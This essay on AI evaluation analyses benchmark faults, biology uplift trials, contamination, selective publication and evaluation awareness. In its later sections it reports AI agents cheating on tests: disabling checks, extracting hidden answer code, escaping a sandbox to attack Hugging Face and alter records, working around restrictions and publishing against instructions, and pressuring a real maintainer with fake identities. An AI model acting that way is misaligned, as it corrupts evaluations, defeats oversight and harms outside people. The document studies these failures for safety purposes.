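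Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The other benchmarks may still be valid, even without that evidence. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers peer-reviewed work up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies released without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests behind recent release decisions.

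Bean and colleagues offer a checklist on which they ask designers to define the property a test is meant to measure, control for unrelated skills, sample questions systematically, analyse the model's errors and explain why the test supports the conclusion. This would standardise how designers argue for a test's validity while leaving them free to design different tests. Bean and colleagues also suggest that designers publish their answers and explain any item they skip.

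### Faults in shared coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified shows how a widely used benchmark can fail to measure what people think it does. OpenAI built it in 2024 from an older set of coding problems, after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them.

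In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that were not in the instructions. One test passed only if the model had created a function called `get_annotation`, although a programmer could fix the problem without it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one problem's tests covered three mathematical bugs when its description included only one. A model could fail these problems because it did not guess the unstated requirements, which has little to do with programming ability.

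The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. If the other 418 were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score, 80.9%, does not show that the leading model had solved almost every sound problem, since models can also solve faulty ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by contamination.

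OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. It estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

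By then, the best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have earned at least ten of those percentage points on broken ones. Some faults can therefore make a score too high and others can make it too low, and a reader cannot tell from the total which effect is larger.

A shared benchmark spreads its faults to every developer that uses it. Developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores for about 18 months before OpenAI audited the benchmark, and OpenAI recommended that they move to another test that was also faulty. A fault that lowers every model's score by a similar amount may do little damage to comparisons between models, but it is more serious for a threshold. If a regulator had set a threshold of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a model could have solved every sound problem and still fallen below it.

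But sharing a test also makes its faults easier to find. When many strong models fail the same question, testers have a reason to inspect it, and outsiders can check the questions that are public. A private test with the same faults might have stayed in use longer. OpenAI also says that AI models now make these checks easier because they can inspect far more tests and solutions than people realistically could.

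The two audits are not enough to show that shared benchmarks get corrected sooner, because nobody has audited a comparable group of private ones. A developer also has less reason to look for faults that lower its model's score when the test measures hacking rather than coding, just as it has less reason to tune the harness. For tests of dangerous abilities, getting the benefit of sharing may require an outside auditor with access to the tasks.

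### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Written biology tests are particularly hard to interpret because the danger depends on what somebody can do with a model's advice. A well-known example is the non-profit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%.

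A model's own score does not show whether a novice could do better by using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this on written and coding tasks by comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Overall accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with language models. The study describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the group's accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

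Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had a full laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions or human help. The models' safety classifiers were off.

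The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models and five people without them succeeded. The table compares these results with those of the written study.

| Test | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 41.3% | 10.4% |
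| Long-Form Virology (written) | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The long-form result suggests that practical skill may not explain the whole difference, since language models gave no clear advantage there even on paper. The studies also used different people and tasks, so the gap between them does not measure how much ability is lost in laboratory work.

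### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the models had no effect, because the results are compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The observed rate in the internet group was 6.6%, so doubling the odds of success would raise it to about 12%. A trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting that increase.

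For a safety decision, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that a study might be designed to detect. By that standard, the trial is fairly reassuring about the models it tested, since the interval ends well below five, but it would not reassure someone who considers a doubling unacceptable.

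Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, the language-model group succeeded about six days sooner on average, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of this group also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. This is weaker evidence than separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. After seeing the low completion rates, the team chose a combined analysis, which estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

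The trial also differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. Participants had easier work because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could work only during the sessions, and a determined attacker might have more time, more skill or better software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

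### Why the trial does not settle the risk from later models

Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, a few days before the trial ended. Whether newer models would help more depends on why these helped so little.

Participants may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained through experience. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, a model that scores better on written questions might not help much more.

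The participants may also have used the models badly. In the language-model group, 40% never uploaded a picture to the model. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice at asking questions might not have been enough.

Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that SecureBio and the think tank RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result may therefore no longer hold. Showing that novices with a 2026 model would succeed would require another trial in which people carry out the work.

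SecureBio scientists also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. However, very few participants in either group completed all the core tasks.

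If the models gave sound advice that novices could not carry out, the written tests measured knowledge correctly, but their results carried over poorly to laboratory work. If the models gave bad advice, the tests may not have measured the knowledge that the work required. Better questions could fix only the second problem.

### What a score leaves out

Some critics think better benchmarks cannot solve this problem, because a decision-maker has to predict how a model will behave with particular users, tools and goals. Even an accurate score records only how often the model succeeded, not how it succeeded or which conditions mattered. These critics want testers to add methods from the social sciences, such as detailed interviews with users and studies of what caused a result.

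The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates how a score can fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. If a model broke into another company's systems during a hacking test and found the answers there, it could get a perfect score. Someone who saw only the score would not know about the break-in, which might be the most important finding of the test.

The biology trial also supports them. The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't show whether people failed because they lacked practical skill or because they got bad advice, and these explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. Researchers needed the transcripts to tell them apart. But those transcripts came from a highly standardised trial, which Hong and colleagues ran with a registered plan and fixed measures of success. A fixed protocol can preserve context if it requires testers to keep full records.

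David Manheim, who has worked on standards for AI evaluation, argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even a bad evaluation gives some information if people understand what it tested. The common alternative, he says, is to make policy without evidence. He agrees with the critics that readers need details of the test and its context, and adds that results are useful only if they can change what somebody does.

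A score can influence a decision even if it doesn't explain the model's performance. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions when they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that results such as those on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards. The developers could act without waiting for proof that novices could succeed in a laboratory. If the danger turns out to be small, the safeguards will have restricted some people unnecessarily, including legitimate biologists.

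A score used in this way still needs some validity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of models could give novices dangerous help, and that a written test gives a high score to 95% of those models and 40% of the others. A high score then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 21%. Most high scores would be false alarms, but a high score could still justify a more expensive study. A low score reduces the chance to about 1%. If only 60% of the dangerous models scored high, a low score would leave the chance at about 7%, a poor basis for ruling out danger.

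A low score is most useful when a model would need the tested ability to give dangerous help, and when testers have tried hard to elicit that ability. This reasoning no longer helps with the latest models on the Virology Capabilities Test, because they score far above individual experts. A high score on the test was a reason to investigate when such scores were new, but it cannot show which of several high-scoring models would help a novice most.

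Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using several benchmark scores to predict the results of uplift studies, and running new human trials as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is too high. This would make benchmarks more useful, but researchers would first need enough human trials to learn how the scores relate to uplift. Even a simple formula combining five benchmarks would have five weights to estimate, and Hong and colleagues' trial alone took eight weeks and 153 people. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies have run their uplift studies with incompatible tasks and scoring, so researchers cannot easily combine existing results. A common protocol for human trials could therefore help establish what benchmark scores indicate about uplift.

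## What happens once developers and models know the test

A test can become less informative once people use it, even if it measured the right thing at first. Its questions can get into a model's training data. Developers can train for a test they know, or run it several times and publish the best result. Models can also cheat or behave differently when they are tested. Standardisation gives developers a common target and makes leaks into training data more likely. Selective publication and cheating would occur without standardisation, and a common protocol can make them easier to catch.

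### Questions in the training data

Contamination usually happens because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published benchmarks, answer keys and discussions of the solutions. If a model can work out the answers to 60% of the questions in a benchmark but has also memorised a quarter of the benchmark, it will score about 70% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6).

Contamination comes from publishing the questions rather than from sharing a protocol. Standardisation makes it worse because people copy and discuss a popular benchmark more than an obscure one, and keep using it for longer. Contamination also undermines comparisons between models over time, one of the main reasons for fixing the questions. Manheim points out that later models' training data often includes tests that evaluators used on earlier ones, and developers cannot retroactively give existing models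 the same training cut-off date.

The effect of contamination on safety depends on the test. In a hacking test, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer might add unnecessary safeguards. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination can make the model look safer than it is.

Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public questions with its scores on new questions of the same kind. If a model scores 80% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 new ones, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new questions might be harder, though, which testers can check with an older model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If the older model does equally well on both sets, contamination is the more likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

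### Training for a known test

Even if no questions leak, a developer that knows the subject and format of a test can train its model on similar material. Manheim compares this to teachers who "teach to the test". Developers have more reason to do this for a shared test than for one nobody else uses, because customers, journalists and regulators all compare the shared results.

Training for a test can be good. If a developer trains its model to refuse many kinds of harmful request, and the test is a fair sample of such requests, a higher score reflects a real improvement. The score is misleading when the improvement does not extend beyond the test.

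Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users write prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The team trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data but the same total amount of training. On ArenaHard, a separate benchmark of prompts similar to the leaderboard's, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The benefit for other tasks was limited.

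Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard. However, a correlation across existing models might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can raise a score without improving the model much more widely, but it does not show how much any company has gained from it.

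Developers also had unequal access to this data for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The same voting system applied to all the models, but some developers could prepare for it much better than others.

### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the best score, luck will usually inflate it, as with the best of several harnesses. For *N* results with normally distributed errors, the average inflation is

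*σ* × ∫ *x* *N* *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*, over all values of *x*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the error, and *φ* and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For ten results the integral is about 1.54, so the published score is about 3.1 points too high. The inflation would be about 1.1 points with two results and 4.5 with fifty.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer may want a low score. Suppose all ten versions have a true score of 52%, and a model may go on general release only if it scores below 50%. Each version has about a 16% chance of scoring below 50%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 82%.

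The versions may also differ in their true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the random error, the best result will be about 4.4 points above the average true score. About half of this gap is a real advantage and half is luck. Retesting only the chosen version would remove the luck and keep the advantage.

Developers can pick favourable results without a shared test, and they have even more to pick from when they can choose among several benchmarks and harnesses. A common protocol removes much of this opportunity if it fixes the number of runs in advance and requires developers to publish them all. However, a famous leaderboard gives developers a stronger temptation to pick, because a small rise in the score can move a model past several rivals.

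Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million Chatbot Arena contests between 243 models from 42 providers, held from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. For the first three months of 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

They also tried the method themselves, submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

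Arena answered that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores still benefits. The more important disagreement is about how large the benefit is and how long it lasts.

The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives conflicting estimates of how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and another at about 50 points for 20. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, also objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

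The margins on the identical copies' scores, about 20 points either way, allow a rough check. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would start out about 20 points too high. The inflation would fall to about 10 points once the chosen version had received as many new votes as it had in private testing. So the problem seems real but much smaller than 100 points, and it should fade if voting continues.

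Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena says that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may submit several versions. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena instead said it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so a developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label.

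Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so the dispute is not evidence that selective publication has distorted a safety decision. But a developer could also publish safety test results selectively, and outsiders would have less data to detect it.

### Agents that cheat

Models can also get scores they have not earned. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two ways this happens. In solution contamination, an agent finds the answer during the test, perhaps on a website, which can happen even if testers wrote the question after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the task as intended.

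In 2025 CAISSI, a centre at NIST then called CAISI, used a language model to search its old test records for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. The shares below are lower bounds because the search could have missed some cheating.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
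| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code passed its tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Overloaded a server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these shares are too small to change a comparison between models. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of guessing tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded.

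More recent results are more worrying. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate is not directly comparable with CAISI's figures, which count only successful cheating and cover mostly older models.

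Standardisation does not seem to be the main reason agents exploit flaws in tests. An agent can exploit a careless scoring program however many testers use it. But publishing tasks makes it easier for agents to look up the answers, and a loophole in a popular benchmark affects everyone who uses it.

Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators agree on shared rules for what agents may do in each benchmark. Without such rules, one tester might treat a web search as cheating and another as good research, and their scores would mean different things. They also advise testers to close loopholes and review the records of each test. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing model a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, plus a general category for anything else. The general category allows a standard review to pick up some behaviour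 its designers did not expect.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can matter much more than you would expect from CAISI's percentages. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that used a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

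| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the testers count cheating as failure, 40% (two out of five) if they discard those attempts, and 70% if they count them as successes. The 20% could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the five tasks honestly, and the 70% could be too high, because it might have cheated on the tasks it could not do. Discarding the attempts can also distort the result. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that provide the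 most information.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If METR had always counted cheating as failure and published only that result, readers would have seen a precise-looking figure with no sign of how much it depended on the rule.

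METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but it made the conclusion depend more on evidence from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported incidents to METR, which suggests that the company might also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model appeared much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A protocol that simply subtracts points for cheating could therefore make a model that hides its cheating look better than one that cheats openly.

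### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when they got out of their test environment. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in at OpenAI's request. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

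METR and Redwood found that the agents behind the attack already had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks as intended. The attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand the scorer, the program that marked their work, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Many press reports instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

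OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents had read public material about the benchmark, including a description of a check on how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked this check, so the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

Correct answers that the agents got by cheating would have looked the same as real solutions, so a score alone would have overstated the agents' ability to do the set tasks. The score would also not have shown the break-in or the agents' ability to cooperate without permission, both of which matter for a decision about release or containment. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack.

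This case partly supports the view that known tests invite gaming, because the agents got ideas about the scorer from public documents. But OpenAI also found that the agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat during training, and that training had rewarded this. The difficulty of the tasks was another cause. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A private benchmark with impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up could have produced similar behaviour.

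### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave well because it recognises a test. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, of their conversations. The rate in real use could be close to 10%. Awareness would not distort the result if the model behaved the same way whether or not it recognised the test.

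Testers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and whether this changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first question. It works with any test built in Inspect, the shared testing software mentioned earlier. It uses records from developers' recent tests and from real use to measure how reliably each model tells testing from real use, and how recognisable each test is. Testers could use the results to replace or disguise the tests that models recognise most easily.

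The second question, whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, is harder to answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the recent research. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, so it is possible in principle. But Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

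A model's output also doesn't fully show whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal processing of every model it studied distinguished tests from real use. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model had mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. If Knecht and colleagues' finding applies to that model, the evaluator may have been too cautious. But decision-makers at least learned from the refusal that the evidence was weak, which they would not have learned from an ordinary pass.

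Models would probably recognise some tests even if every developer wrote its own, because test scenarios often look artificial. A fixed format could make tests easier to recognise, particularly if examples have appeared in training data. Keeping the questions secret would make models less likely to recognise the wording, but they could still recognise a scenario that no real user would create.

### Hidden questions

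The most common remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. NIST announced its AITE programme on 27 July 2026. Developers can submit models, and researchers can supply data and a task for NIST to use in testing leading models. The first three tasks involve quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* describe four phases, growing from very few outside models and tests to a large, continuous programme.

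NIST plans to post the results publicly. If it posts every submission, it will also limit selective publication, which hidden questions alone would not prevent. But none of the first three tasks measures a dangerous ability, so AITE is currently more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence for release decisions.

DualChem, published in October 2026, bears more directly on AI safety decisions. Experts wrote its chemistry questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, whereas other benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale AI expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but FedScoop reports that Scale found no such relationship. The models are unlikely to have simply memorised how to respond, because Scale had held back the questions.

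A hidden test can also leak when testers send its questions to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives them too. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who host their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts sent to those models. A test therefore stays hidden only if the testers run the model themselves or the developer agrees not to keep the questions. NIST says it will protect data and models submitted to AITE as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government material.

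Keeping questions hidden also does little to prevent cheating, because an agent can exploit a badly written scorer without having seen the question before.

### Checking a hidden test

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the questions. The best models' score of about 67% on DualChem might reflect gaps in their knowledge or errors in the answer keys. If 60 of the 600 keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%. Audits of coding benchmarks showed that even questions reviewed by experts can contain many faults. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the questions support Scale's aim of studying how much a model would help a novice.

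*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process, and uses Scale as an example. Scale works for private customers as well as governments, which gives readers a reason to want an independent check. The classified American cyber benchmark is even harder to check because its threshold is also secret. Manheim accepts that auditors may need private tests to stop developers from cheating, but says this necessarily makes the auditors' methods less transparent to the public and policymakers.

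One answer is to rotate the questions. Testers could replace 200 of a benchmark's 600 questions each year, so that none stays in use for more than three years. The 400 questions that carry over would allow direct comparisons between one year's models and the next year's. Rotation limits the damage from a leak, but testers have to keep paying experts to write new questions, and any difference in difficulty between the old and new questions will affect the overall score.

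Testers could then publish the 200 retired questions. If they had chosen these at random and outsiders found faults in 20, that would suggest a fault rate of roughly 6% to 14% in the rest of that year's set. The check would come too late for some release decisions, but it would show how much to trust the organisation's later results. Testers would also have a reason to be careful, because others would eventually see their work.

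Some questions about weapons or hacking may be too dangerous to publish even after retirement. A small group of trusted reviewers could inspect those questions and their scoring in private. Reviewers would need expertise, independence from the test's owner and the right to publish their conclusions. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the right to publish matters. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of METR's conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A better agreement would let the test's owner remove dangerous details but not findings about the test's quality. Reviewers could then report how many questions were faulty and how much correcting them would change each model's score, without revealing the questions.

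## What open-ended testing and monitored use found that fixed tests missed

Reviewers who inspect a hidden test can find faulty questions, but they are unlikely to find a danger that none of the questions covers. Evidence about such dangers tends to come from less structured sources: open-ended testing, which the European code calls for, and monitored limited use, in which a small group works with the model on real tasks while people or software watch what the model does.

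In open-ended testing and monitored use, unlike in a fixed test, the examiner may investigate a surprise. Suppose a model makes an odd network connection during one of the fifty hacking tasks in the earlier example. A tester following a fixed protocol records whether the model solved the task and starts the next one, while an examiner running an open-ended test can read the log, change the task and spend the rest of the week investigating that connection.

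Many evaluations combine open-ended and fixed tests. OpenAI describes the testing it arranges with independent laboratories as open-ended and says outside teams "apply their own methods", but the results include METR's time-horizon estimates, which use a common set of tasks.

### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that, when staff began limited, monitored use of a new model, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

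Many of the failures came from the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this model often kept looking for a way round, and in one case found it after about an hour. It could also reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, which got past controls that check one action at a time.

In one failure, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models efficiently. It found a significant improvement, then published it outside the company against its instructions. The benchmark measures how many training steps a method needs, so its score would have recorded only the improvement.

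OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, gave users better ways to inspect those sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account.

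OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model. The general claim is hard to dispute, but this episode supports it less than it may seem to, because fixed tests that ran for several hours might have caught some of the failures. OpenAI acknowledges that tests designed for models that do shorter tasks may miss such failures.

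The account also comes from OpenAI itself, which does not say how many failures it found, how many situations it replayed or which tests the model had passed beforehand. The company had some reason to favour the conclusion, since gradual release is already its policy, but less reason to invent embarrassing failures. OpenAI's reassurance covers only the renewed internal use of this model. In the same month, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

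### The British runs on the live internet

On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

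AISI fixed much of the design. It set each agent a challenge on one of two prepared networks, isolated the agents from its other systems, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. But agents could reach the live internet and choose their own route to the goal, and AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against strangers.

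A score for solving the challenge would not have shown any of this. AISI found out because a general security alarm went off and its staff were free to investigate. They stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all of them using automated scans and expert reading.

The results do not support a firm comparison between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If they had been, chance would rarely produce such a large gap between two models equally likely to misbehave. Faulty prompts also led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules, though others misbehaved even with the instructions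 they needed.

On his weblog, Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. Those settings are a good reason not to treat the runs as a forecast of ordinary use, as AISI itself says. AISI also cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. But it describes the settings as common in frontier evaluations, and it had not expected behaviour this extensive and severe. Other evaluators using similar settings may have missed similar behaviour, and AISI is now auditing its own past tests for it.

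### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers put agents into real settings on purpose. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, identify five typical features of such work:

- The agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only a few tasks, so people can study each one closely.
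- People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Examiners rely mainly on the agent's logs instead of a single score.

No single feature determines whether an experiment is included. For example, in one experiment, agents built a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) inside an isolated environment. It was included because it was a single long task that people assessed in detail.

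For their own first experiment, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the forms, certificates and privacy policy Apple requires. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was the agent's fault because it had lost track of login details the team had given it.

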